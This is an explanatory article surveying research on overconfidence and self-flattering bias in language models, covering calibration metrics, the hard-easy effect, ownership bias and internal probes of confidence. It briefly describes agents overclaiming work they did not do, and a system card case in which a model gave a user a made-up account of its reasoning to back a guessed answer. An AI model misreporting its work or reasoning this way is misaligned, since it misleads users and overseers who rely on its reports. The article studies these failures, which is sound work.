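# Overconfidence and self-flattering bias in language models, and their effects on task performance

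## What overconfidence and self-flattering bias are, and how they are scored

When language models are asked how likely they are to be right, they often give a number that is too high. Overconfidence is a model's average estimate of its own success minus the share of cases in which it succeeds. Models also tend to favour their own work when they grade it or describe what they have done. Self-flattering bias is the wider term for any tendency of a model to judge its own ability, answers or conduct more favourably than the evidence warrants.

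*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports a simple example of overconfidence from a drawing game. In May and June 2024, the researchers showed hand-drawn sketches to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked it to name what each one depicted. After five practice sketches, for which the researchers gave the right answers, the model predicted that it would get about 10 of the next 20 right. It got an average of 0.93 right over 30 runs. When the researchers then asked how many it thought it had got right, its average estimate was 14.4. Human volunteers playing the same game averaged 12.4 right and estimated 12.9. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model and was unusually bad at this task, so the size of its error doesn't indicate how overconfident current systems are.

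### Four different measurements

Researchers use "confidence" and "bias" for several quantities, and a result about one of them need not hold for the rest.

Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the probability a model gives, in words or numbers, when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The model generates it as text, by the same process as the answer.

A model also assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that it might write next, and researchers can read off the probability of the tokens in its answer without asking the model anything. A correct answer to an open question can take many forms, such as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is spread across them. A low probability may therefore reflect doubt about the phrasing rather than the fact. To avoid this problem, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues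 (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave their models lettered options, so that each answer was a single token.

Bias in how a model judges its own work against other work can be scored without asking the model for a probability. In self-preference, a model acting as a judge scores its own outputs above those of others. In ownership bias, a model is more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. An agent overclaims when it reports work it didn't do, such as tests it never ran. Evaluators can detect overclaiming by comparing the report with the record of the agent's actions, but they have to judge the quality of the work separately.

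### The scores

Stated confidence and word probabilities can both be compared with outcomes. Suppose a model attempts $n$ tasks. On task $i$ it gives confidence $c_i$, and the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Signed overconfidence is

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i).$$

A positive value means the model overestimated its success rate, and a negative value means it underestimated it. Errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that estimates a 0.9 chance of success on half its tasks and 0.5 on the other half, and succeeds on 70% of the tasks in each half, has an overconfidence of zero although both estimates are wrong by 0.2.

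Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancelling between groups. Calibration is agreement between confidence and success: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. To compute ECE, researchers sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

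Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the success rate and average confidence of those answers. Papers set the bins differently. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width, whereas Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of their ten bins.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared distance between each estimate and its outcome:

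$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model that always estimates 50% scores 0.25. The score depends on both calibration and how well the estimates separate successes from failures, so one cannot tell from the score alone which of the two a model lacks.

Discrimination is that second ability taken alone. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. With $n_+$ successes and $n_-$ failures, and ties counting one half,

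$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i>c_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\Bigr).$$

A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The formula uses only the order of the estimates, so the level of confidence doesn't affect the value. Psychologists make the same distinction between absolute accuracy, which is calibration, and relative accuracy.

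### Ten tasks, scored four ways

For example, a model might attempt ten tasks, with a stated confidence of 0.9 on six and 0.6 on the other four. If it solves three of the six and one of the four, its average confidence is 0.78 and its success rate is 0.40. Its overconfidence is the difference, +0.38.

The six tasks at 0.9 confidence have a success rate of 0.50, a gap of 0.40, and the four at 0.6 have a success rate of 0.25, a gap of 0.35. ECE is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, or 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38. It equals overconfidence here only because confidence exceeds the success rate in both groups. For the Brier score, the three successes at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the three failures 0.81 each. The one success at 0.6 contributes 0.16 and the three failures 0.36 each. The total is 3.70, or 0.37 per task.

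AUROC compares each of the four successes with each of the six failures, which makes 24 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 9 pairs, the failure does in 3, and the two are tied in 12. Each tie counts as half, so the score is (9 + 6) / 24 = 0.625.

Subtracting 0.38 from every estimate changes the model's numbers to 0.52 and 0.22. The table shows the result alongside two other models that solve the same four tasks.

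| Confidence on the ten tasks | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on six, 0.6 on four | +0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.625 |
| The same, minus 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 on all ten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 on the four successes, 0.70 on the six failures | +0.40 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 1 |

The subtraction removes almost all of the calibration error but does not change AUROC. Anyone who knows a model's average success rate can correct its average confidence, but the correction adds no information about which tasks the model will fail. The model in the third row repeats the base rate for every task, which gives it a perfect ECE but makes it useless for choosing among tasks. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) also points out this weakness of ECE. The model in the last row is the most overconfident of the four, yet a user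 who kept only answers with confidence above 0.8 would keep every success and no failures.

Gemini's results on the sketches lean towards that last pattern. Cash and colleagues collected a confidence rating for each guess as well as the totals, and Gemini's ratings gave an AUROC of 0.74, close to the human figure of 0.79. Gemini overestimated its total by more than 13 sketches, but it still usually rated its few correct guesses higher than its wrong ones. Its AUROC is uncertain because only about 28 of the 600 guesses were correct, and 11 of the 30 runs had no correct guesses.

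### Before the attempt and after it

It also matters when the model is asked for an estimate. An in-advance estimate, made before the model attempts the task, can help someone decide whether to give it the task. An after-the-fact estimate, made once the model has answered, can help them decide whether to check the answer or trust it. One would expect the later estimate to be better, because the model has more information by then.

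People in the sketch game estimated their scores more accurately afterwards, with their average error falling from 2.95 sketches to 2.36. ChatGPT-4's estimates became less accurate. It named as many sketches as the people did (12.5), but it had predicted 13.2 and afterwards estimated 16.1. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account of the research, quotes Cash as saying that the models "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident" after the task.

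That claim is too strong as a generalization, even for his own data. In January and February 2025, the same team put 22 trivia questions to four models, 100 times each. Gemini 1.5 Flash again grew more overconfident, but two of the four models, both from Anthropic, estimated their scores more accurately after answering. Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 13.2 questions correctly on average and lowered its estimate from 14.8 to 13.7. Claude Sonnet 3.5 answered 16.2 correctly and raised its estimate from 14.1 to 15.1, so it was still underconfident, but less so.

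### Early history, 2020 to 2024

Early studies measured a model's confidence by its word probabilities. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found that these were poorly calibrated when T5, BART and GPT-2 answered questions. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in the right format. They also devised two other measures. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and it needed worked examples in the prompt to be well calibrated. P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate of whether it can answer, which they trained it to produce from the question alone. After training on trivia, this estimate was often badly calibrated on other kinds of task. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI,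 2023) showed that the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer letters closely matched its success rate after the first stage of training, on text prediction. They matched much less well after post-training, the later stage that includes learning from human preferences between replies. Tian and colleagues then gave the first evidence that, in several preference-trained models, stated confidence was often better calibrated than word probabilities, often cutting ECE by about half on their three question sets. Other studies favored different signals. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found agreement among repeated answers more reliable than stated confidence, and Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found word probabilities better on less common questions.

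The GPT-4 result has held up in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects. Average ECE, computed from word probabilities, rose from about 0.06 in the original models to about 0.22 in the finished chat versions, while accuracy improved. Preference training is a plausible cause, because it rewards the reply people like best, regardless of whether the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) supports this with a small but direct comparison of three versions of one Mistral model. The original and the version trained only to imitate sample replies were better calibrated than the version that also had preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated.

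### How much depends on the way researchers ask

Some of the disagreement about which signal to trust comes from how researchers measure confidence. Tian and colleagues put the same science questions to GPT-3.5 in several ways. ECE was 0.234 when the model gave one guess and its probability together, 0.340 when they asked for the probability in a second turn, and 0.065 when the model had to list four guesses with a probability for each. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar spread in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with an ECE of 0.11 using P(True), 0.41 when they asked for a percentage, and 0.45 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high".

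Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how the prompt affects an answer's word probability when the answer stays the same. In most studies, a new prompt also changes the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, which made 20 combinations, and had each model give an answer and a stated confidence in a single reply. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict on correctness fixed, and measured the answer's word probability while changing only the text before it. That text was the bare question in one condition and, in another, the full prompt that had asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct".

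The average word probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the full prompt. It was below the success rate in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the full prompt. Yet the average ECE was almost identical, at 0.309 and 0.308. ECE has no sign, so it did not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence here.

The prompt also changed how well word probabilities ranked the answers. Their average AUROC was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt, while stated confidence, which stayed fixed, averaged 0.702. The signal with the better AUROC switched in 8 of the 20 combinations by a margin that statistical noise does not explain, and the signal with the better ECE also switched in 8. A paper could therefore report either signal as the better one from identical answers, depending on which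 prompt was used to compute the word probabilities, a choice many authors never mention.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess and nothing else. The request for a probability had almost no effect on the ranking. A chat model given only the question can probably begin with a full sentence, so the probability of a short answer reflects format as much as doubt. Kim and Kang do not, however, attribute the shift to any single element of the prompt. They saw the same shift in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before they reply.

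The large numbers in Kim and Kang's main experiment are for word probabilities, not stated confidence. They tested stated confidence in a smaller experiment, where they put an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the standard spelling received 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative. Across all the question sets, a correct answer received only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one, about half the difference between spellings, and in 22% of pairs it received less.

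Stated confidence looks steadier in other tests, at least when the rewording is slight. *Look It Up* (2025) gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 100 queries with two wordings of the request for a score between 0 and 1, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) report an average robustness score of 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models of 32 billion parameters or fewer were less robust. But a correlation does not detect a uniform shift. If the second wording had raised every score by 0.2, the correlation would have been perfect and the measured overconfidence 0.2 higher. An overconfidence figure is therefore most useful when compared with another from the same experiment, under the same prompt.

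## Confidence on easy and hard questions

People tend to overestimate their success on hard questions and underestimate it on easy ones. Psychologists have studied this hard-easy effect since the 1970s. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 11 models. They preregistered their analysis. They also asked for confidence in much the same way on each test, so one can reasonably compare a model's overconfidence across tests.

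Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers classed the other six as chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or 2025.

The models took five existing tests and a new one, LifeEval. On the multiple-choice tests, a model reasoned briefly, chose an answer and gave the probability that each option was right. Its stated confidence was the probability it gave the option it favored. On BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, it gave a single probability for its answer. On HaluEval, the prompt supplied an answer, false in about half the cases, and told the model that the answer was its own. The model gave only the probability that this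 answer was right.

The table averages the 11 models' results on the existing tests. For HaluEval, the success rate is the share of supplied answers that were true.

| Test | Questions | Success rate | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (general knowledge) | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | +10 |
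| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Across all the tests, Michael and colleagues report an average confidence of 88% and a success rate of 79%, a gap of nine points. (Weighting each test's results by its number of questions gives lower levels, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap.) The gap depends heavily on the mix of tests. BoolQ supplied about 40% of the questions, and a set with fewer BoolQ questions and more SciQ questions would have shown less overconfidence, or none.

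The logic puzzles are the most informative of the five, because the same 86 puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and both Gemini models solved at least 95% of them, and none of the four was overconfident by more than five points. The other seven models solved between 29% and 45%, yet their average confidence ranged from 64% to 90%. Llama 3.1 70B solved 38% with an average confidence of 90%.

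The test originally had 230 puzzles, but the researchers kept only those for which every model gave a usable reply. Across the tests they also dropped 54 replies that hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring them. Those replies were few, but they contained the most open expressions of doubt.

### LifeEval

These tests differ in the type of question as well as in difficulty, with logic puzzles in one and science questions in another. The researchers compared them by difficulty only after the fact. They built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the question the same.

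Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, such as an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No actual person is involved. The researchers used the US Social Security Administration's life tables to calculate how likely the guess was to fall within that range. If the model guesses age $k$ with a margin of $r$ years, for someone of sex $s$ who has reached age $a$, the probability of success is

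$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),\qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr).$$

Here $q_i(s)$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i(a,s)$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess succeeds.

With a margin of one year, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% and an actual chance of success of 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% and a 92.0% chance of success. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points between the two margins, while the chance of success rose by 82.

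The best possible guesses would have averaged 56.8%, and every model except Llama 3.1 8B came within four points of that, so almost all the variation between models was in their confidence. The researchers measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence fell as much as it should have on harder questions, and a slope of about 1 means it didn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, with an average confidence of about 80%. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17.

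Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory of the life tables, which are public. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the replies for signs of specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. But it found almost none in the replies from the two Claude reasoning models, whose slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only replies with no such evidence.

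### Could noise produce the effect without bias?

A hard-easy effect can appear in a model that has no bias. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A model correctly tells which kind it is facing 80% of the time. It will then succeed on 74% of the questions that seem easy to it and 26% of those that seem hard. If it states those numbers as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. Yet an experimenter who knows which questions are really hard will find an average confidence of 36% on the hard questions, where the success rate is 10%, and 64% on the easy ones, where the success rate is 90%.

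In general, the best estimate from noisy information lies between what the information suggests and the average for the whole test. If $p$ is the true chance of success on a question, $\mu$ the average over the test and $c$ the model's estimate, then in the simplest version of this account

$$E[c\mid p]-p=(1-\lambda)(\mu-p),$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the model's information about difficulty is. The estimate is too high on questions harder than average, too low on easier ones, and right on average over the test. Michael and colleagues themselves call this kind of regression to the mean the most parsimonious explanation of the effect in people. The limits of the scale can add to it, since an estimate for a question with a 10% chance of success can be 90 points too high but only 10 points too low.

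LifeEval's design rules out part of this objection. The difficulty of a question comes from the life tables, so an unlucky wrong answer cannot make an easy question count as hard. The prompt also states the margin, so a model doesn't have to guess whether its answer must be within one year or 20. Any noise must arise when the model turns that information into a probability.

The limits of the scale can't explain much of the result either. Suppose the models' errors followed a bell curve centered on the true value, and any estimate below 0% or above 100% was set to the nearest limit. The curve would need a standard deviation of about 95 points to raise an average of 9.6% to 34.2%. Estimates with errors that large would be close to random, but the reasoning models' estimates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probabilities, and even the chat models' averaged 0.48.

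Noise of this kind should also cancel out over the whole test. It nearly does for the reasoning models, which had an average confidence of 53.5% and a success rate of 54.2%. The chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a success rate of 52.8%, so this noise does not explain their overconfidence of almost 14 points.

The design cannot show that this remainder is self-flattery. A model that falls back on a familiar number regardless of the question would produce the same result, and Claude Haiku 3 came close to doing so. Multiples of 5% made up 91% of the chat models' estimates. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes an extreme form of this habit in chat-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether they were right or wrong. LifeEval's uncertainty is also mostly about when a stranger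 will die, so a model that is too sure of its guess may be underestimating how much lifespans vary without overrating its own ability.

Good calibration on LifeEval did not carry over to questions of fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence on LifeEval was within half a point of its success rate, but on BoolQ it averaged 99% confidence and got 85% right. DeepSeek-R1 and both Claude reasoning models were also overconfident on BoolQ, by 8 to 12 points, and only o3 was not. Errors in BoolQ's answer key could account for some of the gap. Michael and colleagues suggest that models may also be overconfident because they can lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing. The source of uncertainty is plain from a LifeEval question, but a model with a false belief about a historical event may have no sign that the belief is wrong.

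### Are weaker models more overconfident?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability more than skilled people do. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, claim to have found the same pattern among four models. They put 1,500 questions from each of four tests to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer.

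| Model | Success rate | Stated confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | +18.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | +27.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | +72.4 |

The claim rests mainly on Kimi K2, whose results are hard to believe. It scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where each question has four possible endings to a passage and random guessing would give 25%. A fault in how its answers were read seems a likelier explanation than a lack of ability. Ghosh and Panday also report a standard deviation of 41.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence and treat it as evidence that the model adjusts its confidence to the question. But numbers between 0 and 100 with an average of 86.0 cannot have a standard deviation above 34.7. The value for Gemini 2.5 Pro is impossible for the same reason.

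The trend disappears without Kimi K2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the remaining three models but was more overconfident than Claude Haiku 4.5. If the scoring of the other models is sound, the data show that confidence changed little with difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 99.9% on both ARC, a set of science questions on which it scored 92%, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions on which it scored 60%.

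The study by Michael and colleagues provides better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B, their weakest model, was the most overconfident on the logic puzzles and the only one of the 11 to be overconfident on SciQ. But Claude Sonnet 4, one of the strongest, had the largest error on HaluEval, where its confidence in the supplied answers averaged 96% although only 52% were true. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports larger gaps between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test with ten options per question. The models tested there answered only 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. They were still overconfident when the request was worded differently.

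If confidence stays about the same while success rates vary, weaker models will look more overconfident whether or not they are especially bad at recognizing their own failures. In Cash and colleagues' sketch game, for example, ChatGPT-4's prediction was only about three sketches higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash's, but it named over 11 more. On trivia, Claude Haiku 3.5 predicted a slightly higher score than Claude Sonnet 3.5 did, but answered three fewer questions correctly. Bittel reports that Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the other models across all the team's tasks, which also included forecasting American football games and the Academy Awards.

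Krueger and Mueller argued in 2002 that regression to the mean helps explain the Dunning-Kruger effect in people. To find a real effect in models, an experiment would need to show that weak models are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Average confidence minus average success does not measure this ability, called discrimination.

### Stated confidence and accuracy inside the model

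A model's stated confidence may respond so little to difficulty because it has little connection to whatever in the model predicts its success. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for both in the activations of small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers that researchers fit to predict some quantity, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

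The researchers first asked the model each question 50 times, without mentioning confidence, to measure how often it answered correctly. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, predicted this success rate fairly well. For Qwen2.5-7B, their detailed example, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation on new questions. They then asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve each problem, without solving it. A second probe explained up to 85% of the variation in the model's stated confidence.

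The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This is weak evidence on its own, because two arbitrary directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, and several different probes can predict the same quantity. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions that predicted each quantity and removed them in turn. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power after the success directions were removed, and the success probe kept 72% to 96% after the confidence directions were removed.

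They also showed that the confidence direction affects the model's stated confidence. Adding a multiple of this direction to Llama's activations while the model rated mathematics problems raised its average confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting the same multiple lowered it to 18%. They then used the success probe to set a target confidence for each question and pushed the stated confidence towards it. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen.

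Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information they need to state their confidence accurately but fail to use it. If they are right, a simple explanation for the hard-easy effect is that difficulty changes the activations that predict success but has little influence on the ones that set the stated number. They did not test this on questions of graded difficulty such as LifeEval's. Their correction also doesn't show that the model itself could use the information, because it relies on the success probe, which they trained on records of which questions the model had got right. Anyone with such a probe could read its estimate without changing what the model states.

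When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy went from weakly aligned (a similarity of +0.26) to opposed (−0.63). Miao and Ungar attribute this to interference from reasoning. This claim is less secure, because their prompt asked for the rating first, so the model had not yet written any reasoning when it gave the number. The upcoming task of solving the problem, or just the difference in wording, might be enough to change the activations.

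Other studies of model internals support the separation only in part. Ji, Yu and colleagues, in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, also found that a single direction governs how uncertain a model sounds, but they report that this verbal uncertainty correlates moderately with the model's actual uncertainty, measured by how much its answers vary in meaning. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence and a measure based on word probabilities each partly reflect a common internal signal. That signal separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, so even a perfect readout of it would have been a poor guide to which answers were right in that experiment.

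### Claude Opus 5 and other recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a related problem in a much stronger model. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training and look for recurring behavior. The clearest concerning pattern was that Opus 5 gave confident final answers that its private reasoning did not support. In one case, while solving a visual puzzle about a folded cube, it wrote in its reasoning that the net was unclear and that the usual answer to such puzzles was B. It then told the user that it had examined how the diagonals met at the edges, and answered B.

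Most of these cases involved mathematics. Anthropic calls their number surprising but gives no rate. Its monitoring of internal use found that fewer than 0.01% of completions contained seriously misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer. But it covered different tasks and counted only severe cases, so the figure doesn't indicate how common unsupported confidence is. Users who tried the model before release also complained of overconfident claims, which it often retracted later with a show of apology. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos 5, check a draft of the assessment against internal records, and its review included an objection that the draft understated measurements of this pattern.

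Opus 5 nevertheless had a near-perfect score on Anthropic's "overconfidence" test. In that test, a colleague suggests a faulty command for an unfamiliar software tool, and the model should read the documentation before it runs anything. This measures caution before acting, and a model can do very well on it while still presenting guesses as conclusions. Anthropic says it plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

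It also tested Opus 5 on factual questions from AA-Omniscience, without a search engine. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis built this benchmark because, they argue in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), most tests encourage overconfidence by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining to answer scores zero. A model therefore gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

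Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 and a 6% higher rate of false answers. If those are percentage points, Opus 5 declined about 17 points fewer questions, and about two-thirds of the net additional answers were right. The change is favorable under the benchmark's scoring, but it gives more false statements to users who cannot tell which answers are guesses.

Artificial Analysis (2025) defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus refusals, leaving out correct answers. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, a newsletter post by karozieminski, relays the company's figures from spring 2026, which were 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. So GPT-5.5 gave a wrong answer to 86% of the questions it didn't get right and declined the other 14%. The rate measures how readily a model guesses, but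 it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5, if asked, would have given those guesses a confidence of 90% or 40%.

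## The same answer judged as the model's own and as someone else's

On HaluEval, Michael and colleagues told the models that the supplied answers were the models' own, but didn't also present them as someone else's, so we can't tell from the results whether being told this raised the models' confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the two conditions by moving an answer from the model's side of a conversation to the user's.

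A chat model reads a conversation as one text, in which a chat template (a fixed set of markers) separates the user's turns from the model's. Researchers can write both the user's turns and the model's. In one condition, the user's turn contained a multiple-choice question, the model's turn contained an answer, such as "C", and a second user turn contained a request for the model's confidence that "your answer" was correct. In the other condition, a single user turn contained the question, the same answer and a request for the model's confidence in "the answer". The ownership bias is the model's confidence in the first condition minus its confidence in the second.

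The researchers tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three open families: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). They measured confidence with P(True), with a percentage, and with seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. On MMLU, their main test, they put each of a question's four options in the answer slot, one at a time. The model would have chosen at most one of the four, so most of the "own" answers were the model's only in the sense that they appeared in its turn.

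They then repeated the experiment on MMLU without the answer options, on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the average difference in confidence, in percentage points, between an answer in the model's turn and the same answer in the user's turn.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | +15.8 | +18.1 | +26.8 |
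| MMLU, no options | +7.5 | +16.5 | +19.6 |
| GSM8K | +19.5 | +10.1 | +13.5 |
| TruthfulQA | +9.4 | +8.0 | +10.9 |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 26% higher confidence", is the average gap across the six models, in percentage points, for phrases on MMLU. On that test, every model was more confident in the answer when it appeared in its own turn, under all three methods. The gap was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B's percentages and 46 points for Qwen3 30B's phrases. A smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found gaps of 8 to 22 points on MMLU, so the bias isn't limited to small open models.

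### Post-training and the chat format

Unlike the original text predictors, chat models have had post-training and normally run inside a chat template. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the post-trained models without the template, using the plain prompt they gave the original text predictors.

The average ECE of word probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22, and post-training alone accounted for about five-sixths of that rise. Post-training also caused most of the worsening in calibration when the researchers asked for confidence explicitly. The template raised average ECE slightly further, but it didn't make every model worse. Llama 3.1 8B's percentages, for example, were better calibrated with the template than without it.

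Where the answer appears within the template matters more than the template itself. For percentages, the same models had an average ECE of 0.549 without the template, 0.608 with the answer in the model's turn of the template, and 0.429 with it in the user's turn.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

Based on the experiment, the proposed remedy is for a developer to put the model's answer in a user's turn, along with the question, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct. This requires no training and works with any chat model. The table gives the average effect on MMLU.

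| Method | ECE, model's turn | ECE, user's turn | Brier, model's turn | Brier, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.297 | 0.208 |
| Percentage | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.547 | 0.352 |
| Phrases | 0.501 | 0.240 | 0.433 | 0.181 |

The models were still overconfident when the options appeared in the user's turn. Only one of a question's four options is right, so a model's confidence in all four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 135% and 243% in the user's turn, compared with between 198% and 315% in the model's turn.

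The lower ECE doesn't show whether discrimination also improved. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure it directly, but their Brier scores give some indication. A model that rated every option at 25% would score 0.1875 without distinguishing between any of them. Even with the remedy, the average scores for P(True) and percentages are worse than that, and the average for phrases is only slightly better.

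The average for phrases includes a Brier score of 0.060 for Qwen3 4B with the remedy, which is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. A score that low is possible only if the model's ratings separated right options from wrong ones very well. Together with its ECE of 0.13, the score implies that someone who saw only the ratings could pick the right option at least 83% of the time, but the model itself picked it 73% of the time. When the researchers plotted the ratings for all the models, they generally saw no clear separation between right and wrong answers.

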